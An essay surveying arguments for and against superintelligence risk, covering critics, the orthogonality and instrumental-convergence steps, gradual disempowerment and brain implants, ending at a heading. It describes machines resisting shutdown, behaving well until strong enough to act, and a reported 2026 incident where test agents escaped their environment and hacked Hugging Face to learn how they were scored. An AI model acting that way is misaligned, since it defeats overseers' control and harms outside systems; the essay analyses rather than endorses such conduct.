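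Lanier's standard example, from the 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, is translation software. It learned from the work of human translators, whom nobody paid for this use. When the public credits the machine, it overlooks the translators' contribution. In 2023 Lanier proposed thinking of AI as a collaboration among all the people whose work went into it. He also warns that people can make a machine look clever by lowering their standards, as when they let a program's recommendations shape their taste and then marvel at how well the recommendations suit them.

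Lanier is right that translation software depends on the work of human translators, and this is a good argument for paying them. But that dependence does not limit what machines can do next, any more than learning from a teacher limits what a student can do. Lower standards may explain why people find a chatbot wise, but they do not explain why a computer-checked proof is valid.

The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia called the singularity a myth in his 2017 book *Le Mythe de la Singularité*. Like Gray, he compares it to Gnostic religion. He also accuses believers of treating what is possible as probable. He likens the technology companies that encourage them to firefighters who start fires, because the companies warn of a danger of their own making and offer themselves as the rescuers. Meanwhile, he argues, they are taking over functions that used to belong to governments.

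The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a similar complaint about possibility in 2016 and directed it at both sides, which he described as rival churches. The "Singularitarians" believe that a dangerous superintelligence is coming, and the "AItheists" believe that no machine could ever be truly intelligent. Floridi thought both were wrong. He argued that the Singularitarians exploit an ambiguity in the word "could" when they say that "AI could become superintelligent". A person who already feels unwell could be sick tomorrow. The same person could also be a butterfly dreaming of being human, but only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. Floridi thought superintelligence was possible only in this second sense.

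Floridi's judgement was defensible in 2016. He argued that machines succeed where people rearrange the world to suit them, as a dishwasher needs a rack and a sealed box. Today's language models can handle ordinary writing that nobody rearranged for them, and they help to design their successors. Superintelligence may still never come, but it is now a plausible possibility, like Floridi's example of falling ill, rather than a merely logical one, like his example of being a butterfly. His distinction between the two remains useful because it puts the burden of proof on believers, as Thorstad does.

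### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most ambitious version of the ideological charge in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to overcome human limits
- Extropianism, an optimistic form of transhumanism from the 1990s
- singularitarianism, which wants to bring about a good singularity
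- Cosmism, which looks forward to spreading through space and defeating death
- Rationalism, an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future

Torres, in *TESCREAL*, treats the ideologies behind that acronym as a single movement that produced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's usual name for something like human-level AI. The paper also claims that the movement descends from Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' prejudices persist in the movement and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

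Some of this history is accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The singularity thesis also helped to create the industry that is now testing it. The founders of DeepMind, for example, met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

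It is a mistake to treat the bundle as one creed. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. The members also disagree about what to do. DAIR quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, imagine nearly identical futures. Even if they do, many of the altruists want to slow AI down, so a legislator cannot infer from the shared label what either group will lobby for.

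*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' own language about millenarian hopes to Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If a religious origin discredited an idea, it would discredit this criticism too.

The paper's best argument is about testing and does not depend on the history. Engineers test a system against the job they built it for. For example, they can check a program that reads X-rays against patients with known diagnoses. A machine meant to do everything has no defined job, so no set of tests could cover its uses. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with specific purposes. Pessimists have their own reasons to fear a machine that nobody can test properly, though Gebru and Torres count many pessimists as members of the movement.

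Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, made a broader case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, suits businesses that need endless growth, and promises escape from all limits, including death. He also doubts that anyone will upload a mind. Becker is persuasive about the harm this ideology can do. People who expect a future AI to fix the climate have an excuse not to cut emissions now, and at least one policy writer has cited superintelligence as a reason not to worry about climate change. But Becker's account of why billionaires like the idea of a singularity cannot show that the idea is false, since many of them like rockets, which work, for similar reasons.

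### Promises and warnings as advertising

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term that makes a collection of unrelated programs sound like one developing mind. They think language models produce plausible text without understanding it. Talk of superintelligence makes these products look like early versions of it, which attracts investors and helps employers justify replacing workers. In their view, "boosters", who promise paradise, and "doomers", who predict extinction, advertise the same product, since both tell the public that it is immensely powerful.

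The science writer Philip Ball took up the argument in Prospect in October 2026, after warnings from researchers had caused alarm in Britain and America. He accepts that AI is dangerous, and his list of real harms includes stolen work, lost jobs, disinformation and the power of the companies themselves. But he objects that the industry sets the terms of debate. He says journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best, and treat outside critics as a token opposition. Ball also calls the usual idea of AGI arbitrary, because it covers the abilities that developers can measure and sell and leaves out others, such as empathy. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, which supports Ball's point because it defines AGI mainly by its commercial use.

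A company could plausibly profit from frightening people, because a product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and expensive safety rules can keep out smaller competitors. Fear of a future catastrophe can also distract governments from present harms. Ball quotes the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who warns that people who regulate for "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. The artist and scholar Grba (2025) names opportunism as another motive for speculation about AI.

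GPT-2 is a good example for the critics. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of this language model, saying that people might use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. Nine months later the company released the model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The charge that the singularity is a sales pitch fits other cases badly. Good and Vinge had no AI products to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Axios reported that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence with human goals. A company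 would not advertise a product by announcing that it had no plan to make it safe. Delaying a model also costs a company revenue and gives its rivals time to catch up.

Critics answer that these people are sincere but mistaken. Ball thinks the industry has promoted its myth so successfully that the industry now believes it too. Newport replied to the September warnings in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligence at all. A short delay does a company little harm and earns it a reputation for responsibility.

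Sincerity is no proof, and training language models does not make someone an expert on the fate of civilisation. But if a warning counts as marketing when it comes from an executive, and as a symptom of successful marketing when it comes from someone who resigned, then no warning could ever count against the charge. The critics are then only explaining why people say the machines are dangerous, rather than testing whether they are. A better test is evidence that does not depend on anyone's motives. The computer-checked proof about fluid flow is valid however much OpenAI gains from it, and it makes the charge that AI is mostly hype much harder to sustain than it was when *The AI Con* appeared.

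### Interests on the sceptical side

Scepticism can be profitable too. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that companies might use doubts about superintelligence as tobacco firms had used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. Tobacco firms could delay regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe, by persuading the public that the science was unsettled. The same strategy would work well for superintelligence, because nobody has built a superintelligence and honest experts disagree about it.

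Baum found only hints of such a campaign. Some technology executives had dismissed the danger at a time when their companies faced pressure for regulation. Some academics had an interest in playing down grand predictions, because the field had lost its funding when earlier ones failed. But of 45 projects trying to build AGI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. The tobacco firms had done the opposite, so the behaviour that Bender, Hanna and Ball try to explain is real.

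Some social pressure also works against the doubters. An artist who attends AI policy discussions reports in Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* that people who question the technology's power first apologise and insist that they are not sceptics. A company can gain from fear if it leads to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or from reassurance if it leads to no rules. The chance to gain from a claim is therefore a reason to check it more carefully, whichever side makes it, but it cannot show which side is right.

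### Is the singularity inevitable?

Critics can dispute the claim of inevitability without questioning anybody's motives. In Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues that talk of superintelligence comes from centres of power and has little to do with scientific consensus. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his main point, that people who accept AGI as inevitable "stop asking whether it should be built" and leave a few technologists to decide the future.

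Kurzweil argues that a law of history makes the singularity inevitable, and this argument fails. Chip density kept doubling because companies and governments paid for more and more researchers, and they could have stopped paying. They have let other technological trends end. Airliners became faster for half a century, until Concorde crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. Concorde retired in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it, mainly because airlines could not make money from one.

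Competition is a better argument for inevitability. Vinge thought nobody would hold back while rivals pressed ahead, and Good came to agree. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, recalls that by 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction", since international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Gray sees no chance of a pause. He thinks humanity cannot take control of AI because it is a multitude of people with conflicting aims, not an agent. He does not expect one godlike mind to result, an idea he calls a relic of monotheism, and thinks rival AI systems might instead fight and wreck one another.

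Gray is right that humanity does not act as one, but treaties do not require it to. Suppose two companies would both prefer that nobody build a dangerous machine, but each would rather build it than come second. Each will build it if it expects the other to, and will stop if it can verify that the other has stopped. Either outcome can last, so the companies' expectations help decide which one occurs. An executive who tells everyone that AGI is inevitable therefore makes a race more likely. If one company would rather win than have both stop, verification is not enough, and someone must be able to penalise that company for building.

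*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argues by analogy with dangerous technologies that people have declined to deploy, though it admits that the analogies are imperfect. Many countries ban human cloning, and nobody has credibly reported doing it. But cloning a person brings little profit and no military advantage. Biological weapons are a closer but less encouraging parallel. Most countries renounced them in a 1972 treaty, and the Soviet Union then secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them.

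The physicist Anthony Aguirre fears superintelligence as much as Gray does but regards building it as a choice. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. Such limits would be easier to enforce than a ban on an idea, because few factories can make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But the limits would become less effective as software improved. If software efficiency doubled every year, a data centre at the legal limit could do 32 times as much AI work after five years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

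## The view that superintelligence would be a disaster

Pessimists such as Aguirre accept most of what Good and Vinge predicted but expect it to leave people worse off. They disagree about what would cause the disaster: the machines themselves, people who misuse them, or a war over whether to build them.

### From Joy to Yudkowsky and Soares

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a wide audience in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large government programme, but Joy expected that small groups with the right knowledge would one day be able to make organisms or machines that copied themselves. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

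Kurzweil asked whether Joy would tell cancer patients that society was cancelling their treatments because someone might misuse the same technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a ban on AI research would fail because governments could not verify it. Joy's proposal is more practical for AI now than when he made it, because AI now needs large data centres, but it is hardly more practical for biology.

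Hugo de Garis, who spent years trying to build artificial brains, feared a war over superintelligent machines more than the machines themselves. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that the great political question of the century would be whether to build "artilects", machines of godlike intelligence. "Cosmists" would regard building them as humanity's purpose, and "Terrans" would regard them as a threat to the species. The Terrans would have to act before the machines existed, so de Garis expected a first strike, followed by a war that would kill billions.

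De Garis estimated the death toll by extrapolating from the rising tolls of past wars, which is no more reliable than any other extrapolation. The two camps now exist, but so far the opponents have used ordinary politics. Common Dreams reports on a march in London against extinction by AI, and on a bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

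The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, because it could redesign itself ever faster while people evolve slowly. He later said the danger was competence, not malice, and compared such an AI to an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric dam but has nothing against the ants that live there. Hawking made the warning famous but did not develop it much.

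In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years. As Thorstad summarises the argument, a single project would then probably gain a decisive lead, and its machine could form a "singleton", a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world. Bostrom added that a machine with hostile goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to act on them. One ending of *AI 2027* follows this pattern. In the passages that Pinker quotes, the machine waits until its developers believe they have made it safe, brings cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

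Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. They want a worldwide treaty to stop the research, and they think governments should be ready to destroy a data centre that violates it, even at some risk of war. Such an attack would closely resemble the first strike de Garis predicted.

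### Whether a clever machine could have any goal

The case that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares make has three main steps:

1. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal.
2. Most final goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to keep people from shutting it down.
3. A machine much more intelligent than people would get its way against them.

Bostrom calls the first step the orthogonality thesis. The usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it takes everything apart for raw material, including people. In his 2026 letter, Pinker calls this story preposterous, but he accepts the principle behind it. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that goals are separate from the intelligence that serves them.

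A few critics reject the principle because they think greater intelligence brings better moral judgement, an argument that Danaher described. Thorstad mentions this reply in a footnote but adds that the machine would also need a suitable moral motivation. That is a demanding condition, since a machine could understand ethics without following it, as a historian can understand an extinct religion without practising it.

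A better objection is that the first step shows only that the machine could have bad goals, which doesn't rule out good ones, and developers decide how to train it. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* concludes that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers do not set goals directly. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can tell from the billions of resulting numbers what the system will aim for in a new situation. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers get only one attempt with a machine strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

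The comparison with evolution is limited because developers can inspect, test and retrain a model, and natural selection did none of this on purpose. Shapira reports in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, believes research on aligning AI with human aims is going better than expected. Turner still puts the chance of disaster at one in four. Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence about a system clever enough to recognise a test.

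The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether a chess program "wants" to win, although much of their argument depends on machines that really want things. This is Searle's objection again, and it has the same answer, which is that the program's opponent loses whether or not the program wants anything.

### Whether it would seek power

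The second step is known as instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the journalist Drew Clark lists the intermediate aims that would serve almost any final goal: staying switched on, keeping the goal from being changed, acquiring resources and improving one's own abilities. A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do it while switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not value its own existence.

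Turner helped to turn this idea into mathematics. In a much simplified version, a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes highest, nine goals in ten favour staying on. With n outcomes open to a running machine, the share is

n / (n + 1)

so the more a machine could do while it runs, the more goals would give it a reason to keep running. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the result depends on how one counts the possibilities. The calculation treats all goals as equally likely and assumes that the machine pursues its goal perfectly. Training does not pick goals at random.

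Pinker's best-known objection is to this step. He wrote in 2015 that being smart "is not the same as wanting something". He thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting the psychology of an ambitious male primate onto machines. Natural selection gave some humans a drive to dominate, but nothing similar has shaped computers. *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same point about the survival instinct.

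Pinker's objection applies to the robots in films but not to Bostrom's argument. Bostrom derives power-seeking, without assuming a drive to dominate or survive, from a machine's goal and its ability to find means to that goal, an ability that Pinker himself calls intelligence.

A harder objection to answer is that a machine need not pursue its goal at any cost. An assistant who has to book a flight by Tuesday gains almost nothing from taking over the world first. Drew Clark rejects the view that a rational agent must always maximise something and prefers Kant's idea of acting on principles that everyone could follow. Most people pursue their goals without robbing banks. If developers can train machines to respect similar limits, step 2 is much weaker, but it is unclear whether a machine would still respect them when breaking them would help it succeed.

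In 2015 Pinker was confident that engineers would add safeguards in time, as they do with table saws and cars, because he thought AI was progressing slowly and human-level AI was decades away. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his 2026 letter, says he has since admitted that he did not foresee how recklessly companies would release language models. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and recommends careful engineering under independent oversight.

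### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off their usual safety controls and was running many agents in parallel, each on its own problem. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world, but they found ways to communicate, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Singal adds in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that they also hacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

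Pessimists regard this as a preview. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the agents had acted "entirely of their own accord". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces a post in which he calls the attack a warning shot and hopes it will make American companies more willing to agree on a slower pace.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures on AI at Stanford, thinks the public has mistaken an accident for something out of a film. He told the political writer Yascha Mounk that the test environment had failed, that the agents had not broken out of anything, and that the episode brought to mind "incompetence and negligence". The alarming number of agents was one program running many times over to save time. He said disabling the safety controls was reasonable in a test, but compared it to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens.

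Kaplan corrects some misunderstandings, but a car without brakes hits whatever is in front of it, whereas these agents found a route nobody had planned for them and followed it together. They did this to get a good score and needed no wish to dominate anyone, as step 2 predicts. Negligence does not make the episode reassuring, since the pessimists never assumed that developers would be careful. But the break-in is weak evidence about step 3, because the agents did not have to resist a determined attempt to stop them.

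Better test environments should end such incidents if Kaplan is right, but if the pessimists are right, more capable models will escape those environments too.

Kaplan argues more broadly that the idea of extinction by AI is "made-up" and comes mainly from films. He considers it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, though he has suggested that something like human-level AI may already exist. Stories of artificial beings that turn on people do go back at least to *Frankenstein*. But a danger first described in fiction can become real, as Wells's atomic bombs did. Mounk raised the possibility that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the science fiction in their training data, in which case the stories would add to the danger.

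### Whether the smarter side would win

For the third step, Bostrom compares people with gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without identifying the abilities that would put a machine in the position humans hold over gorillas.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was among the most intelligent people who ever lived, but if it means skill with abstract problems, the most intelligent people do not run the world. In his view, power comes mostly from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate, while AI companies are training their models in a different skill, writing code.

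This is the best argument against step 3, and it also changes the meaning of the gorilla comparison. No single human was a match for the animal kingdom. Humans took over because they cooperate in large groups and pass on what they learn, but machines can do both. One of Patel's readers replied that a single AI is already a collective, because people can copy it and its copies can share memories. People may also willingly give machines authority, as a company does when it lets an AI agent spend money.

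In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell ridicules the hope that people could just switch a superintelligence off. He says this treats the machine as too stupid to think of the possibility. His answer applies only to a machine already far cleverer than people, and developers may have time to practise stopping its weaker predecessors.

In an article for the magazine Persuasion, Kaplan asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the pessimists' argument and see how much more plausible it becomes. A criminal might use AI to design a deadly virus, but researchers could use the same AI to design a vaccine. This is a fair point about misuse, although defence can take longer than attack, since someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to billions of people. It is a poor answer to the fear that the AI has the wrong goals, because the defenders would then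 be relying on the same AI they needed protection from.

Human extinction would also be hard to cause. Thorstad cites a growing agreement that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. A machine that could crash banks or misfire weapons would be very dangerous, but the harm would still fall far short of what the pessimists predict.

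### Disaster without an explosion

Thorstad's main objection is that the third step gets most of its plausibility from the intelligence explosion. If an explosion is unlikely, he sees three difficulties for anyone who still expects a catastrophe. Slower progress gives rival projects and governments time to respond, which makes it harder for one machine to take control. A machine without the overwhelming abilities Bostrom describes would have to defeat humanity by ordinary means, such as hacking, money and persuasion. And if the danger is further off, safety research on today's systems may not fit later ones, and future generations, richer and better informed, may be better able to deal with it.

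The first two difficulties are serious for Bostrom's argument. The third assumes that without an explosion the danger must be distant, but AI could improve steadily and still become dangerous within a few years.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that could happen without an intelligence explosion or a machine seizing power. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Culture has also always needed people to create it and pass it on. If AI comes to do all this better and more cheaply, institutions can carry on without most people and will have less reason to look after them.

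The changes reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to spend on lobbying. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason to favour them over its citizens, much as some governments with oil revenue can ignore theirs. AI-made news and entertainment influence what voters ask for. Any firm or country that keeps people in charge falls behind its rivals, so none can easily stop alone. Humanity may eventually lose its influence over its own future permanently, even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants.

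Joy had already quoted a version of this fear from Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with bombs. Kaczynski thought people might come to depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. Patel describes a similar future, in which automated firms outcompete everyone by normal commercial means, though he offers it as a correction to stories about a scheming superintelligence.

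Gradual disempowerment avoids Thorstad's first two difficulties, because no single machine has to take over and none needs extraordinary powers. But a slow decline gives people many chances to notice and vote for something else. Governments also already support pensioners, whose labour they do not need, though workers have an interest in pensions because they expect to grow old, and machines would have no similar interest in supporting humans. The larger weakness is that the theory requires AI to replace people at almost everything. As long as some essential tasks need humans, the people who do them can bargain, and Aghion and his co-authors doubt that the last such tasks will disappear. The recent fall in American workers' share of output fits the theory, though automation may not be the cause.

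This is the pessimists' argument least weakened by doubts about superintelligence, and the one that leaves people the most time to act.

### The warnings of 2026

The fear of superintelligence reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, though not fake. He also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

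According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. But he also said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon, and said that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He too called the risk from present models low, and said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes his colleague Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In August, Anthropic had judged the risk of a catastrophe initiated by its AI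 to be low, but with less confidence than before.

According to Prospect, Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Hinton's own estimate is 10% to 20%. Alexander's estimates have ranged from one in five to one in three.

Robbins quotes Pinker, who calls such odds "moods with decimal points". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* also finds them baseless, and argues that nobody has a method for assigning probabilities to this kind of event. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces an earlier passage in which Pinker complains that believers build a chain of abstract reasoning and add one dubious assumption after another.

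If a disaster requires several steps, their probabilities multiply. With six steps, each having an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is about 26%. At 50% a step, it is less than 2%. A pessimist can answer that there are many routes to disaster and any one would be enough. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance of disaster is about 40%. Since nobody can measure any of these numbers, the result depends heavily on how the forecaster divides up the story. The estimates are therefore evidence that informed people are worried, but weak evidence of how likely extinction is, and the risk is not necessarily small.

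Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, separated what Coxon knew from what he was guessing. Coxon had worked at both companies and could report what people there thought, but some of his other claims fell outside his expertise. Marcus also argued, according to Talking Points Memo, that most of the industry's pessimists know very little about the fields they expect the catastrophe to come from. This is a good reason to include biologists and security experts in the discussion, but it is a weaker objection to a danger that would come from the machines' own skill in those fields.

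In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, that people might lose control of a system "1,000 times smarter" than they are, and that the industry should not accept a handover of society to AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of Wang's essay but noted that Wang called for the industry to depart from its "default path" without saying that Meta would slow down or that a government should make it do so. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence and instead fears the authoritarian people who control the software.

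## Merging humans with machines, and the objections to it

Some people who take the danger of superintelligence seriously, including Musk and Altman, hope to escape it by merging human minds with machines. They argue that machines could not leave people behind if people became superintelligent too. Critics reply that merging may be impossible or too slow to help, and that it could destroy the people it is meant to save.

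### The case for merging

Chalmers lists four possibilities for humans in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation (for example in a virtual world of their own), inferiority in a world shared with the machines, and integration, which means becoming superintelligent themselves. He is left with integration, because he thinks isolation would cut people off from progress, while inferiority would make human lives less significant and might not work at all, since the machines would run so much faster.

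Kurzweil expects the line between human and machine to vanish. He thinks the result will still be human, because he defines the species by its urge to go beyond its limits. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants to link brains to computers without surgery, using tiny particles that people would inhale through the nose (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

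Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 to let people live in symbiosis with AI. He says the obstacle is how slowly people can get information out of their heads: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow."

In the 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight. People should therefore want humans and machines to form a single team whose members care about one another. Otherwise, humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Altman thought the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media feeds shape how they feel. It could take the form of electrodes in the brain, or everyone could become close friends with a chatbot.

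This definition is too broad for the argument. A friend can have different aims, so friendship with a chatbot does not create a single team. The merge may also have begun with machines steering people, since Altman complained in the essay that he had become addicted to the internet and found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do.

Other critics object to the goal. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even Altman's good outcome would mean the extinction of the species, and The Nation (2026) contrasts his recent promise to build tools that "augment and elevate people" with the 2017 essay. People who chose to change themselves would not have suffered the kind of extinction pessimists fear. But the objection stands if the change destroys those who choose it, or if people have no real choice.

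### Implants, gradual replacement and uploading

There are three main ways to merge humans with machines. An implant leaves the brain in place and connects it to a computer. Gradual replacement swaps the brain's parts for artificial ones until nothing biological is left. Uploading copies the mind to a computer by scanning and simulating the brain.

Chalmers describes how gradual replacement and uploading might work. In gradual replacement, a tiny device attaches to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes over its function and moves on to the next. The simplest kind of uploading would destroy the brain. Technicians would freeze it, slice it into thin layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the data into a simulation. A scanner that could record a living brain in the same detail would leave the original person alive, but no such scanner exists. Chalmers also considers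 whether a superintelligence might reconstruct dead people from their writings, recordings and medical scans.

He thinks people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. If so, an implant is at most a first step, though it is the only one of the three that anyone has tried.

### What implants can do in 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a magazine profile with the same title as Altman's essay. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up signals from nearby neurons, and software turns them into cursor movements.

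Some of Arbaugh's threads later slipped out of place. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports Musk's statement that only 10% to 15% of the implant was working, which was still enough to control a cursor. Neuralink changed its methods, and the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own figures. Several participants have matched the 8 to 10 bits a second that Neuralink gives as the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) One participant passed 10 bits a second in his first week, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute.

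Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that an implant from the BrainGate research project enabled a paralysed man to type 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of them. Devices that need no surgery are far slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people who used a headband to point at targets managed less than 0.5 bits a second, compared with about 5 or 6 with a mouse.

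Few people have these implants. In a post quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery for 2026. Neuralink had 21 participants that January and a little over 30 in November, when American regulators allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental.

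These devices are a great success for the people who use them, but they are much weaker as evidence for merging. They give paralysed people back something close to ordinary speed, and they record attempted movements, which is very different from sharing thoughts with an AI. They also work almost entirely in one direction, out of the brain, and putting information in is harder. For decades, every patient with an eye implant remained legally blind, although in a 2025 trial a newer implant called PRIMA let most participants read letters and words again.

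Altman co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which announced $252 million of funding in January 2026. It hopes to use ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of putting electrodes in brain tissue. The company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", according to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026).

Hanson raised a broader doubt about enhancement in 1998, in a reply to Vinge. He expected people to use up the easy ways of making humans more intelligent, after which each further gain would be harder. Schooling, good nutrition and coffee are probably among the easy ones. His point is persuasive for drugs and other adjustments to a brain that evolution has already tuned, but less so for added hardware, which was never available to evolution.

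### Mapping and emulating a brain

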